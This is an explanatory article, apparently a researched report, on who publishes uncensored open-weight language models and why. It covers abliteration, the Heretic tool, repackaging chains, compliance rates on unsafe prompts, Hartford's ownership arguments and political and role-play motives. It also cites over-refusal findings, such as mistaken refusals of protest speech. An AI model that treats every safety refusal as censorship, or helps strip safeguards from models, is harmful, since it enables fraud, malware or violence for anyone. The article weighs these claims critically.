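# Who publishes uncensored versions of open AI models, and the reasons they give

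## What an uncensored derivative is and who takes part in making one

An uncensored model is a language model that somebody has altered to refuse fewer requests. It is nearly always based on an open-weight model, which a company such as Meta, Google, Alibaba or Mistral AI has trained and released for anyone to download. The company usually trains the model to decline certain requests before releasing it. Other people, mostly individuals and small groups who publish under handles, weaken or remove that training and put the result online for free. They have published thousands of these derivatives since 2023, and their reasons include ownership of one's own computer, fiction writing and security testing. Critics answer that people can use the same models for help with fraud, malware or violence. The word "uncensored" comes from the makers and reflects their view that a refusal is a form of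 censorship, though researchers who oppose the practice use it too.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of ChatGPT's and Claude's main models on their own servers, where they can watch requests, add filters and fix faults. Users of an open-weight model hold the weights themselves, and the developer no longer sees what they do with them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of such models, uses "open-weight" instead of the looser "open-source" because "open-weight" covers any downloadable weights, regardless of the licence or how little the developer discloses about the training.

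Models learn to refuse requests in a late stage of training, when the developer shows them when and how to decline. Some harmful requests still get through, and some users complain about refusals of innocent ones. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a person who can change the weights can change the refusals. This differs from a jailbreak, which is a cleverly worded prompt that gets a forbidden answer out of an unaltered model. A company can later block a jailbreak, but it can't patch an altered model on someone else's computer, and that model will answer without a special prompt.

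"Uncensored" is a matter of degree. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The altered models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Altered models still refused sometimes, and one unaltered model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied 39% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to show that models labeled uncensored usually do comply more often than unaltered ones.

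### The hub and the model card

Most of the publishing happens on Hugging Face, a website where people store and share AI models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with its own page, whose address combines the account name and the model name. The site publicly records each repository's downloads, likes, creation date and tags. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used these records to study 2 million models, and the people who count uncensored derivatives use them too.

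Sources disagree on whether Hugging Face's rules allow such models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, treat the uploads as breaches of the company's content policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reads the policy more narrowly, as forbidding models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, which would not cover every model without refusals. The company's conduct fits the narrower reading. In October 2026 it took down one model whose name advertised offensive hacking, while thousands of other altered models stayed up.

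The front page of a repository is its model card, which the uploader writes. Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, calls for a description of the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its test results. A block of labels above this text lists the language, licence, tags, datasets and base model, which is the model the new one was made from. The hub classifies the new model's relation to its base model as "finetune", "adapter" (a small add-on to the base model), "merge" or "quantized". None of these four labels indicates a change in refusals. An uploader who has removed refusals can disclose this in the model's name, a tag such as "abliterated", or the text of the card, but some uploaders do none of these.

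Model cards are the main public evidence of why people make these models, but they are patchy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hub and found cards for 498 of them, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure. Lin and colleagues found that the card for one uncensored model, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, didn't say what the model was for or whether it had safeguards. They worked out what it was from its listed training data, a dataset known to contain harmful content.

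### Ways of altering a model, and compression

The methods fall into three broad kinds:

- **Retraining:** the maker trains the model further on example conversations after filtering the refusals out of them.
- **Direct weight editing, or abliteration:** the maker changes the weights themselves to suppress refusals, without any retraining.
- **Merging:** the maker blends the weights of two or more models into one, which can combine an uncensored model's compliance with another model's skill in, say, reasoning.

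Lin and colleagues distinguish ordinary retraining from retraining on harmful material. The difference matters when guessing at intent, because a person who filters refusals out of the data wants a model that answers everything, while a person who trains on harmful text wants a model that is better at producing it. The label "uncensored" doesn't distinguish between them. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was made by merging other models, and it refused less than BlackSheep-24B, one of the models used in the merge.

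Compression is a separate step that doesn't remove refusals. It makes a model smaller by storing each weight with less precision. The most common size among the models Sokhansanj collected was about 8 billion weights. Such a model needs about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, 16 at 16 bits, and 4 at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The compressed copy may be less accurate, but it behaves much like the model it came from. A compressed copy of the developer's own release therefore still refuses what the developer trained it to refuse, while a compressed copy of an uncensored derivative still complies. The second most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a compressed one. Of the repositories Sokhansanj collected, 53.5% held files in GGUF, a format for running models on consumer hardware.

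### Four roles

A tool author writes the software that alters models. A producer applies a method to a model and publishes the result, which is called an original. A merger blends an original with other models. A redistributor takes a model that someone else has altered, compresses or converts it, and publishes the new copy.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), gives the fullest count by role. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals, 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for every original. Two thirds of the total were therefore repackaged versions of existing models. At least 1,055 accounts produced models and at least 1,011 redistributed them, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed.

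A producer decides to remove refusals from a model, while a redistributor may simply convert whatever people ask for. 10a Labs observed some redistributors running public request queues, and it saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with the producers whose work they copy. We can therefore learn little about the motives of the account that supplied the file most people run from the reason on a producer's model card.

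The roles sometimes overlap. The project behind Heretic, a tool that automates direct weight editing, also has an organisation account on Hugging Face, where members publish and curate models they made with the tool. Some producers also compress their own models.

### From one alteration to many repositories

In an invented example of how the roles fit together, a company releases Lark-8B, a chat model with 8 billion weights and ordinary refusal training. Within days, a producer edits out the refusals and uploads the result as Lark-8B-abliterated, which is about 16 gigabytes. No one else in the example changes the refusals on purpose. A user asks for a smaller version, and a redistributor uploads Lark-8B-abliterated-GGUF, a repository that offers the same model in half a dozen file sizes. A second redistributor converts the producer's model for Apple computers. A merger blends the producer's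 model with one that writes good fiction and calls the result Larksong-8B, so users can't tell from the name that refusals were removed. The first redistributor converts that model as well.

Hugging Face now holds five repositories, under four accounts, that all come from a single alteration. Someone then adds the model to Ollama, a separate registry whose software can download and start a model with one command. A user at home downloads a file of about 5 gigabytes from there and can then use the model offline, possibly without ever having seen the producer's model card.

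Repository names sometimes record the whole chain. One listing on Hugging Face is named "mradermacher/Huihui-Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct-abliterated-i1-GGUF". The account mradermacher is the redistributor, Huihui stands for the producer huihui-ai, Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's programming model, "abliterated" describes the alteration, and GGUF is the format. Producers also publish on other registries themselves. On Ollama, huihui-ai's 55 altered variants of one DeepSeek model had been downloaded 672,800 times by June 2026.

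Chains like these are normal on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of all model downloads there go to models two or more steps removed from the first release. Lin and colleagues traced 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face to at least one of five other platforms. 10a Labs argues that removing a producer's repository does little to reduce supply, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. It bases this on the number of copies and did not track which models survived a takedown, so the argument is strongest for popular models and weakest for the many that nobody copied.

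### Dates and counts

The consumer market for chat models began in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first widely used releases with "uncensored" in their names, including Eric Hartford's WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, appeared in spring 2023. In Sokhansanj's data, the monthly number of new derivatives rises from that summer, after Meta released Llama 2. People began editing model weights directly in 2024, after Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. This editing required knowledge of those internals until models made with Heretic, which needs only a single command, began to appear in November 2025.

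The number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public, and later counts are higher. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 models with the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. In September, the French web consultant Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, found 8,159 with the word "abliterated" alone. These last two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts tags and the other a word. All of the figures count repositories, and a repackaged copy usually keeps the word, so they can include the same model more than once.

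Wider searches give larger totals for earlier dates. Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also match models whose refusals nobody has changed. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort its search results and discarded 30% as false matches, leaving 12,182 models, but no human checked the sorting. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 by tracing how models and datasets are related. They count any model without proper safeguards, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is a developer's own release and not a derivative.

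The largest difference comes from repackaged copies. *The ATOM Report* excludes them when it counts a model's descendants. Applying that rule to the figures from 10a Labs leaves about 4,000 originals and merges, a third of the headline number. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many times somebody set out to make a model refuse less, while the larger is a better guide to how easily a user can find such a model.

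These models are a small part of Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories made up about 0.4% of the models on the site at the time. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of users per model, and one person who downloads the same file onto three machines adds three downloads.

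## The argument from ownership and the charge of censorship

Hartford's *Uncensored Models*, published in May 2023, gave four reasons why people should be able to make and use models that don't refuse. Hartford had just released several such models. Many open chat models of the time had learned their refusals from OpenAI's ChatGPT, because developers trained them on its answers. Hartford called the values and limits that a model learns in training its "alignment", and described ChatGPT's as American in culture, obedient to American law, and liberal and progressive in its politics.

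### Four arguments and a concession

Hartford's argument from culture is that American popular culture is one among many, so no company should put its values into everyone's models. Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, he says, each deserve a model of their own. He rejects the idea of a single correct alignment, and adds that even if one existed, it would not have to be OpenAI's.

The argument from lawful use is that refusals block legal uses of a model. A novelist may want help with a character who tortures and murders, and some people want erotic role-play. Hartford also defends plain curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one.

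Hartford argues from ownership that a model on a person's own computer should do what that person wants, just as a toaster, car, lighter or knife does. "I do not want it arguing with me," Hartford writes.

The argument from layering, which Hartford calls composability, is for people who do want limits. Hartford writes that anyone who wants to give a model their own values has to start with one that follows instructions but has no alignment yet, because otherwise there is nothing to build on.

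These arguments support different kinds of models. If every group deserves a model that reflects its values, some of those models will refuse a lot, and one for a strict religious community might refuse requests that ChatGPT accepts. The argument from lawful use supports a model that makes fewer mistakes about what to refuse. Layering requires a model without refusals, but only as a base for building something else. Only the argument from ownership directly supports a finished model that answers everything.

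The bomb example is also weaker than the one about the novel. A curious person and a bomb-maker can type the same question, and a model that answers one will answer the other. A developer has to set one refusal policy for everyone who might ask, even though Hartford is right that curiosity isn't a crime.

Hartford concedes that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that popular chatbots on easily accessed websites should resist dangerous questions, including those about bombs and methamphetamine. Refusals also protect the company that runs such a service from political, legal and publicity trouble. Hartford's argument therefore applies to models that people run themselves.

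That boundary was clearer in 2023 than it is now. Software such as Ollama can make a model on a home computer nearly as easy to reach as a website. Altered models have also moved onto websites. The Dolphin project, which Hartford helped to start, now publishes under its own account, and its *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes a model made with the company Venice.ai. The stated goal was to make the most uncensored version possible of a Mistral model. According to the card, this version is the default for all users of Venice's public website. Hartford's essay does not support that use, and his concession counts against it.

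### The short version on the model card

The card for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, one of Hartford's first models, shortens the essay to a statement of purpose and a disclaimer. The purpose, on the account now named QuixiAI, is the argument from layering. Hartford left out training answers that contained "alignment / moralizing" so that other people could add alignment "of any sort" later. The card doesn't mention culture, fiction or ownership.

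The disclaimer is longer than the card's statement of purpose. It warns that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for whatever they do with it, as they would be with a dangerous object "such as a knife, gun, lighter, or car". It also says that publishing the model's output counts as publishing one's own words, and that the user can't blame the model. The essay ends with a similar line about a knife, a car and a lighter. Cards from the following two years kept the comparison. The card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, published by the same group under an earlier name, Cognitive Computations, lists a knife, a gun, fire, a car and the internet.

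The disclaimer is reasonable as a statement about users, since a person who uses a model to defraud someone is to blame for the fraud. But it leaves out the uploader, who chose to remove the refusals and offer the result to anyone. It also can only influence people who read it, and many users of redistributed copies may never do so.

### Whether ownership settles publication

Owning a computer gives a person a good claim to alter the copy of a model on it. Publishing is a separate act, because the uploader gives the altered model to strangers with their own purposes. Hartford goes from "my computer" to concluding that the open-source community should build and publish uncensored models, but gives no argument for that step. The comparison with tools doesn't justify it either, because many countries license drivers and gun owners and set safety standards for the goods manufacturers sell. Someone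 could agree with Hartford about the toaster and the knife and still think the public should have a say in what gets released to the public.

A defender could answer that owners who can't alter a model themselves will only have an obedient computer if someone else publishes an altered model. That was a fair point in 2023, but Heretic has since automated the alteration, so owners depend less on other people's uploads. Taking the uploads down would also stop fewer people now.

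Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's developer, argues directly for publication, which fills the gap in Hartford's essay. Weidmann told NPR, in the report that Michigan Public carried, that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the present structure of power will become permanent. This argument assumes that altered open-weight models can match what the powerful have. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report, which the NPR report cites. Public access to altered models would narrow the gap in power, but a government or company with an unrestricted closed model would keep that lead.

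Much of what people want from ownership has nothing to do with refusals. Cognitive Computations lists four complaints about the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

- They control the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.
- They change or retire model versions, sometimes without notice.
- They apply one alignment to every application.
- They can see every query.

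Running an unaltered open-weight model on the user's own machine already solves three of these problems, because the user writes the system prompt, can keep the same version and shares no queries. The user needs a model with different training only to address the complaint about alignment.

### Whether anyone adds the values back

The argument from layering is the only one of Hartford's four that depends on what other people do with the model after its release. The WizardLM card's description of the model as an ingredient is accurate if most users add their own values to it. If most run it unchanged, they are using it as a finished product, and the argument describes an option few people take.

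The later cards describe a much easier way for users to add alignment. The WizardLM card suggested further training, which takes data and skill. On the Dolphin 3.0 card, the alignment layer is a system prompt, and the slogan is "You decide the alignment." A user can write a system prompt in a minute or leave it out, though the card warns that without one the model will behave in a default way that may not suit them. The card's sample prompt tells the model to write code only in the language Go and adds no ethical limits.

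Hugging Face's public records don't show how many users write such prompts, because the prompts stay on the users' machines. Its page for Perplexity AI's R1 1776, an altered version of a DeepSeek model, lists 11 further-trained versions, one adapter, one merge and 12 compressed copies. So other people train altered models further, but the list doesn't show whether they added values, a language or a skill. In the larger count by 10a Labs, compressed copies outnumbered merges by about 15 to 1, so people republish a model in a smaller size far more often than they blend it into a new one.

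The Venice model's maker did add a layer, which was for role-play. This is one example, but it comes from the project that has kept closest to Hartford's essay. The evidence shows that people can build on these models and sometimes do, but it gives no reason to think that the typical user adds their own limits.

Perplexity started from a model with heavy political restrictions and retrained it to behave differently on those subjects, so the premise that one must start with a model without any alignment is also too strong.

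### Three things that people call censorship

Makers use "censorship" to mean at least three things. A model may have inherited state censorship, refusing to discuss what a government forbids. It may have a company's political or moral slant. Or it may refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with fraud. A person can object strongly to state censorship and still want a model to refuse to help with fraud, so it matters which kind a maker means and which kinds the alteration removes.

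A model that declines to write about an armed uprising may be refusing because of the violence, the politics or both. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tries to separate these causes by erasing the political content from a model's internal representation of a request, leaving the potential harm in place, and checking whether the model still refuses. The method learns what counts as political from 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts on taboo subjects that aren't political.

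### State censorship and R1 1776

DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example of state censorship in an open-weight model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek trained the model under constraints required by the Chinese state, and the official app adds filters that interrupt answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Running the model at home avoids the filters but not the trained censorship, which the paper calls "substantial but partly editable".

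The AI search company Perplexity says it made *R1 1776*, an edited version of R1, to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" while keeping the model's reasoning ability. According to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity then tested the result on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it was fully uncensored. The model card doesn't mention requests about weapons, fraud or malware.

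Outside tests found that Perplexity had removed most, but not all, of R1's censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a crawler that gets a model to list subjects it avoids, then checks each one with sample requests. The crawler was run on the 70-billion-weight versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776. DeepSeek's version refused to criticize the Chinese Communist Party, and in 96% of its refusals it ended its reasoning almost as soon as it began. Perplexity's version stayed uncensored at full precision, but refusals that followed the party line returned when it was compressed to 8 bits per weight.

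That result is an exception, because a compressed copy usually behaves like the model it came from, and it affects the copies that most people can run at home. The language of the request also made a difference. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports a test by a developer known as xlr8harder, who asked models to comply with 50 requests critical of the Chinese government. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese.

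In the same crawl, every model Rager and colleagues compared, including R1 1776, still refused requests about fraud, human trafficking and harassment. Some of R1 1776's refusals may come from Meta, because the 70-billion-parameter version builds on Meta's Llama 3.3, but Perplexity's retraining left them in place. Perplexity is the clearest case of a maker that used "censorship" in a narrow sense and removed roughly what the word covered.

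### Why an answer can keep its slant

Most makers use abliteration, which suppresses refusals in general, rather than retraining a model on hundreds of political topics. Some users expect abliteration to remove political censorship as well. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested that expectation by comparing two models, a Qwen model from Alibaba and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company Nvidia, with their abliterated versions. Ko asked all four models whether they agreed with opposing statements about Taiwan and other subjects, in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Scores ran from −1, for full agreement with the Chinese government's position, to +1, for full agreement with the Taiwanese government's.

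Abliteration removed every refusal about 1989 from the Qwen model and raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. The altered model still affirmed, in English and in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. In Nvidia's model, abliteration changed the scores by 0.06 at most. The choice of Chinese characters had a much larger effect. Before abliteration, the model gave a 91% probability of "yes" to the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when it was written in Simplified characters, and 6% when it was written in Traditional characters.

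Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the subject. The study also covers only two pairs of models, both heavily compressed. But the comparison within each pair doesn't depend on anyone's view of Taiwan's status, and it shows that a model can stop refusing to answer without changing its position.

Models probably learn the position from their training text. Ko found that, in 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used the Chinese government's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same mechanism across countries, with governments that control their media influencing models' output through the training data. Removing refusals can't undo this, because the influence is in the answers.

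In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, which is a refusal or a canned reply, from soft censorship, which is an answer that omits or plays down something important. Abliteration is aimed at hard censorship. The researchers asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from all of these countries showed some censorship, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience, and a model rarely used both kinds on the same subject.

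### The complaint about company slant

The home-audience pattern supports Hartford's view that models carry the culture of the company that made them. Weidmann's complaint, in Michigan Public's report, is that a "very small set of entities" determines what is acceptable. Weidmann calls the result a stifling intellectual climate.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, provides independent support for this complaint. Researchers asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such speech and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so no local law required the refusals. Google's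 Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

The Thai example is hard to classify as either state censorship or company slant, because an American company's model applied a foreign government's rule to a user in a third country. The Board couldn't tell whether deliberate restrictions, safety training or biased data had caused the pattern, and it warns that a model's own explanation of a refusal is unreliable. The Board used few prompts, but a gap of 20 percentage points is hard to dismiss. The makers are right that some refusals suppress legitimate speech. But the Board recommends a much more limited remedy than removing refusals altogether. It wants companies to check their models for such effects and disclose the government demands they receive.

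Removing a model's slant requires changing its answers as well as its refusals. Hartford tried to do both by filtering refusals and "biased answers" out of the training data. Someone had to decide which answers were biased, so the filtered model reflects that person's judgment in place of OpenAI's. Perplexity made a similar judgment when it retrained R1 with answers it considered factual. Hartford's project began partly as a protest against the American culture built into models, but Quixi AI, the group he founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, adapting the American constitution's wording on guns.

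### Refusals of dangerous requests

According to its account page, Heretic is a tool that "removes censorship (aka 'safety alignment')" from language models. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) quotes a similar tagline, "fully automatic censorship removal". This wording equates all safety training with censorship, so that a refusal to discuss Tiananmen and a refusal to help with fraud both count as censorship to be removed.

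Ko points out that abliteration targets a model's reaction to harmful requests, and that makers test their altered models on such requests but not for political stance. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that altered models complied far more often than unaltered ones with prompts about matters such as election disinformation, criminal instructions and evading regulations. Abliteration is therefore most reliable at removing the refusals that are hardest to describe as censorship, and least reliable at removing political slant.

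Weidmann answers that a model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use is a consequence of its being a tool. On this view, any refusal, whatever the subject, lets someone else decide what information a person can get. This position is consistent and explains why Heretic doesn't distinguish between the senses of the word. But examples of political censorship don't justify answering the fraud question, so anyone who takes this position has to defend answering it on its merits.

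The models under Heretic's own account show that the project's concerns go well beyond politics. One repository is named "XORTRON.CriminalComputing.LARGE.2026.3". The name isn't a protest against state censorship, though it may be a joke and is poor evidence of what the model can do.

The three makers' aims and results compare as follows; QuixiAI and Cognitive Computations are the same group.

| Maker and model or tool | What the maker objects to | What the alteration does |
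|---|---|---|
| QuixiAI, WizardLM-13B-Uncensored | Built-in alignment and moralizing | Leaves refusals and moralizing answers out of the training data, whatever their subject |
| Perplexity AI, R1 1776 | Chinese state censorship | Removes most political refusals, with gaps in Chinese and after compression; refusals about fraud remain in the tested version |
| Cognitive Computations, Dolphin 3.0 | Companies' control over alignment, versions and data | Hands the choice of limits to whoever writes the system prompt; the card gives no refusal test |
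| Heretic, the tool | All "safety alignment" | Suppresses refusals in general; a political slant can survive |

### What users of local models say

The cards show what makers say in public. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies people who use open models, through r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models on one's own computer. The team collected posts and comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely read 134 much-discussed posts and 2,270 comments. One researcher labeled the remarks by theme.

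Thirty-four remarks fell under censorship. In 26, the writer said that nobody should censor models, and in the other 8 that uncensored models give a truer picture of people. One member argued that blocking sexual content makes a model worse at reasoning, because flirting and romance are part of ordinary life. Another thought an uncensored model could show how people think in aggregate, and found the results "pretty dark". Neither remark is about governments or political parties.

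Other concerns came up much more often. The researcher counted 284 remarks about tinkering, 144 about cost and 129 about privacy. These are counts of remarks in threads the team chose for their relevance to openness, so they don't show how many users hold each view. They do suggest that most discussion of running models locally concerns benefits that an unaltered model also provides. The remarks come from forum members, most of whom may never have published a model, and the data end ten months before models made with Heretic began to appear.

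The members who did object to refusals made arguments much like Hartford's. They called the safety filters of commercial models paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members in the sample also saw little risk in misuse, reasoning that bad actors will exist whether or not open models do. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether such models make bad actors more numerous or more capable, which is what concerns critics of publication.

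### Giving models more than one set of values

Critics can accept the complaint about culture and still oppose uncensored models. Pluralistic alignment means building models that can reflect the values of many groups, and personal alignment extends this to individual users. A developer could let users choose a political outlook, a religious tradition or a tolerance for violent fiction, while keeping a short list of requests that the model refuses for everyone. Every interest group could then have its own model, as Hartford wants, without anyone releasing a model that has no limits.

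Some evidence suggests this is practical. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen model a four-sentence system prompt, and its scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 in English and both forms of Chinese, which removing the refusals alone had not achieved. Because the model had already lost its refusals, the experiment doesn't show that an unaltered one would be as easy to steer, and instructions might not override a developer's training on other subjects. R1 1776 offers a different kind of support, since Perplexity changed the answers on one group of subjects and left refusals elsewhere alone.

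Some users ask for roughly this. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA, discussing what they wanted from a future version of Google's Gemma, asked for user-defined personas and for looser content filters where the existing ones were too strict. A developer could grant both requests and still have the model refuse to help build a bomb.

The reply works less well against the argument from ownership. A short list of values to choose from can satisfy someone who objects to a particular set of values, but not someone who objects to anyone else having the final say, however reasonable the list is. The list would not answer Weidmann's complaint, because the small set of companies would still write it.

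Letting a wider public decide the list would answer part of that complaint, but pluralism still needs some limit, or it would amount to having no refusals at all. Hartford's principle that every interest group deserves its own model leaves open what to do about a group that wants help with violence. A pluralist has to exclude that group's requests, and so has to say who may exclude them. The pluralist reply also depends on companies offering the choice. Until they do, a novelist or a critic of the Thai monarchy who meets a mistaken refusal can download an altered model, but that model will also answer the questions that Hartford thought a public chatbot should resist.

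## Role-play and fiction as reasons

Hartford mentions the novelist as one of several examples, but some creators make uncensored models mainly for fiction. Much of that fiction is role-play, in which a user and a model take turns writing a story and the model speaks as one or more characters. The user often supplies a character card, a short text listing a character's traits, likes, quirks and goals. Character cards are unrelated to model cards.

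### The case for fiction without refusals

Crime novels need murderers, war novels need atrocities, and much fiction includes sex. Erotica about adults is legal in many countries, so a model's refusal to write it may rule out work that a human author could publish. SicariusSicariiStuff, an account known for role-play models, similarly complains in the card for *Negative LLAMA 70B* (2025) that companies' models refuse to give information anyone can read on Wikipedia, and promises a model that will analyze the Marquis de Sade's work in graphic detail.

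A refusal disrupts role-play more than ordinary question answering, where the user loses only one answer. In role-play, the model drops the character and replies as an assistant, perhaps forty turns into a story, and the user has to delete the reply and try again. Drummer, who publishes role-play models as TheDrummer, checks whether a model refuses in "soft or hard ways". A hard refusal is explicit, while in a soft one a villain might abruptly have a change of heart.

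Some evidence suggests that standard models play villains poorly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had leading models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and the models played characters less faithfully as the characters became less moral. They had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The paper's hypothesis is that safety training conflicts with the task. That is plausible, though subtle villains may simply be harder to write. SicariusSicariiStuff advertises the subtle malice those models often lacked on the model card for *Impish Nemo 12B* (2025), claiming that its characters use insinuation, manipulation and, if provoked, force.

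Fiction justifies a model that will write about any crime, but it rarely requires one that gives accurate instructions. A story can show a poisoning without naming a dose that works, and few readers will mind. But a user can ask a fictional chemist for a real recipe, and it would work just as well outside the story.

### The complaint about timid prose

Role-play creators also complain about models that refuse nothing but still write badly. They call the problem positivity bias, a tendency to steer stories towards kindness, reassurance and happy endings. The Negative_LLAMA_70B card gives quite mild examples of the alternative. A character should have sore legs after a long journey, and one whom the user has seriously angered might hit back without being told to.

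Drummer theorizes that a model's language shows how it perceives the world. On this account, a model limited to positive language is also limited in imagination, just as an innocent person can't imagine murder and gets confused when forced to deal with it. The comparison is loose, since a model trained on thousands of crime novels has almost certainly learned about murder. But good evidence supports the practical complaint that assistant training makes fiction narrower.

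West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared models that had been through this later training with base models, which have only learned to continue text. The base models did better at creative writing because the trained models' writing was more pleasant but less original. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models' stories are more predictable than professionals' work. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories written from the same kinds of prompts and found that models' stories resembled each other more than human stories did. Adjusting how randomly a model picks its words could add variety in models without preference training, but it had little effect in models with that training.

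Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that human raters liked, and it affects much more than refusals. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how this training narrows the range of theme, emotion and style, reviews earlier work on the causes. Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data rather than the models' initial training text. Another group blamed raters' systematic preference for familiar text. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* also found less variety in larger models.

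The creators are right that training a model to be an assistant tends to make its fiction blander, but none of these findings isolates refusal training as the cause. If the blandness comes mostly from what raters liked, suppressing refusals will produce a model that agrees to write the scene but still writes it blandly.

### Bland stories from models that no longer refuse

DavidAU, a prolific publisher of horror and fiction models, reports on the card for *Qwen3.5 27B Polar Rev1 Uncensored Heretic* that the model refused 6 of 100 test requests, while the original refused all 100. DavidAU also warns that its horror, swearing and sex scenes can still be "bland" next to those of a model trained on uncensored material. Users may have to prompt it more specifically, for instance by listing the swear words they want. This is DavidAU's impression, not the result of a controlled test, but makers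 have little reason to invent faults in their own models.

A model can also be good at fiction while refusing many requests. DavidAU's Gemma The Writer 9B refused 98 of 100 test requests before an edited version cut that to 10, according to Featherless' *Gemma The Writer 9B HERETIC Uncensored Abliterated* (2025), a listing on a model-hosting service. For the role-play model Rocinante X 12B, Featherless lists 87 refusals before editing and 9 after. These counts show that both fiction models were released with most of their refusals in place, but not that either refused to write dark stories, because makers usually run these tests with plainly harmful requests.

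The Dolphin project made its role-play and adventure model by putting its own Venice Edition through two further stages of training. Venice Edition already refused only 2.2% of requests, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, so the extra training must have been mostly for something other than removing refusals.

People also merge models for similar reasons. The uploader of *Negative Drummer* liked Negative_LLAMA_70B but found its prose too dry, so they blended it with Drummer's Anubis. Anubis is wordier but has a positivity bias, which Negative_LLAMA_70B could offset. Featherless describes another merge that took low censorship from Negative_LLAMA_70B and formatting from a second model. In both cases, compliance was only one of the traits the person merging the models wanted.

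On the model card for *Qwen3.6 27B Uncensored*, HauhauCS reports no refusals in 465 tests and says the model is otherwise exactly what its original developer intended. Leaving the rest of the model unchanged is a reasonable goal for someone who objects only to refusals. Role-play creators usually also dislike the writing style the original developer gave the model, so abliteration alone often doesn't satisfy them.

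### What the creators say their models are for

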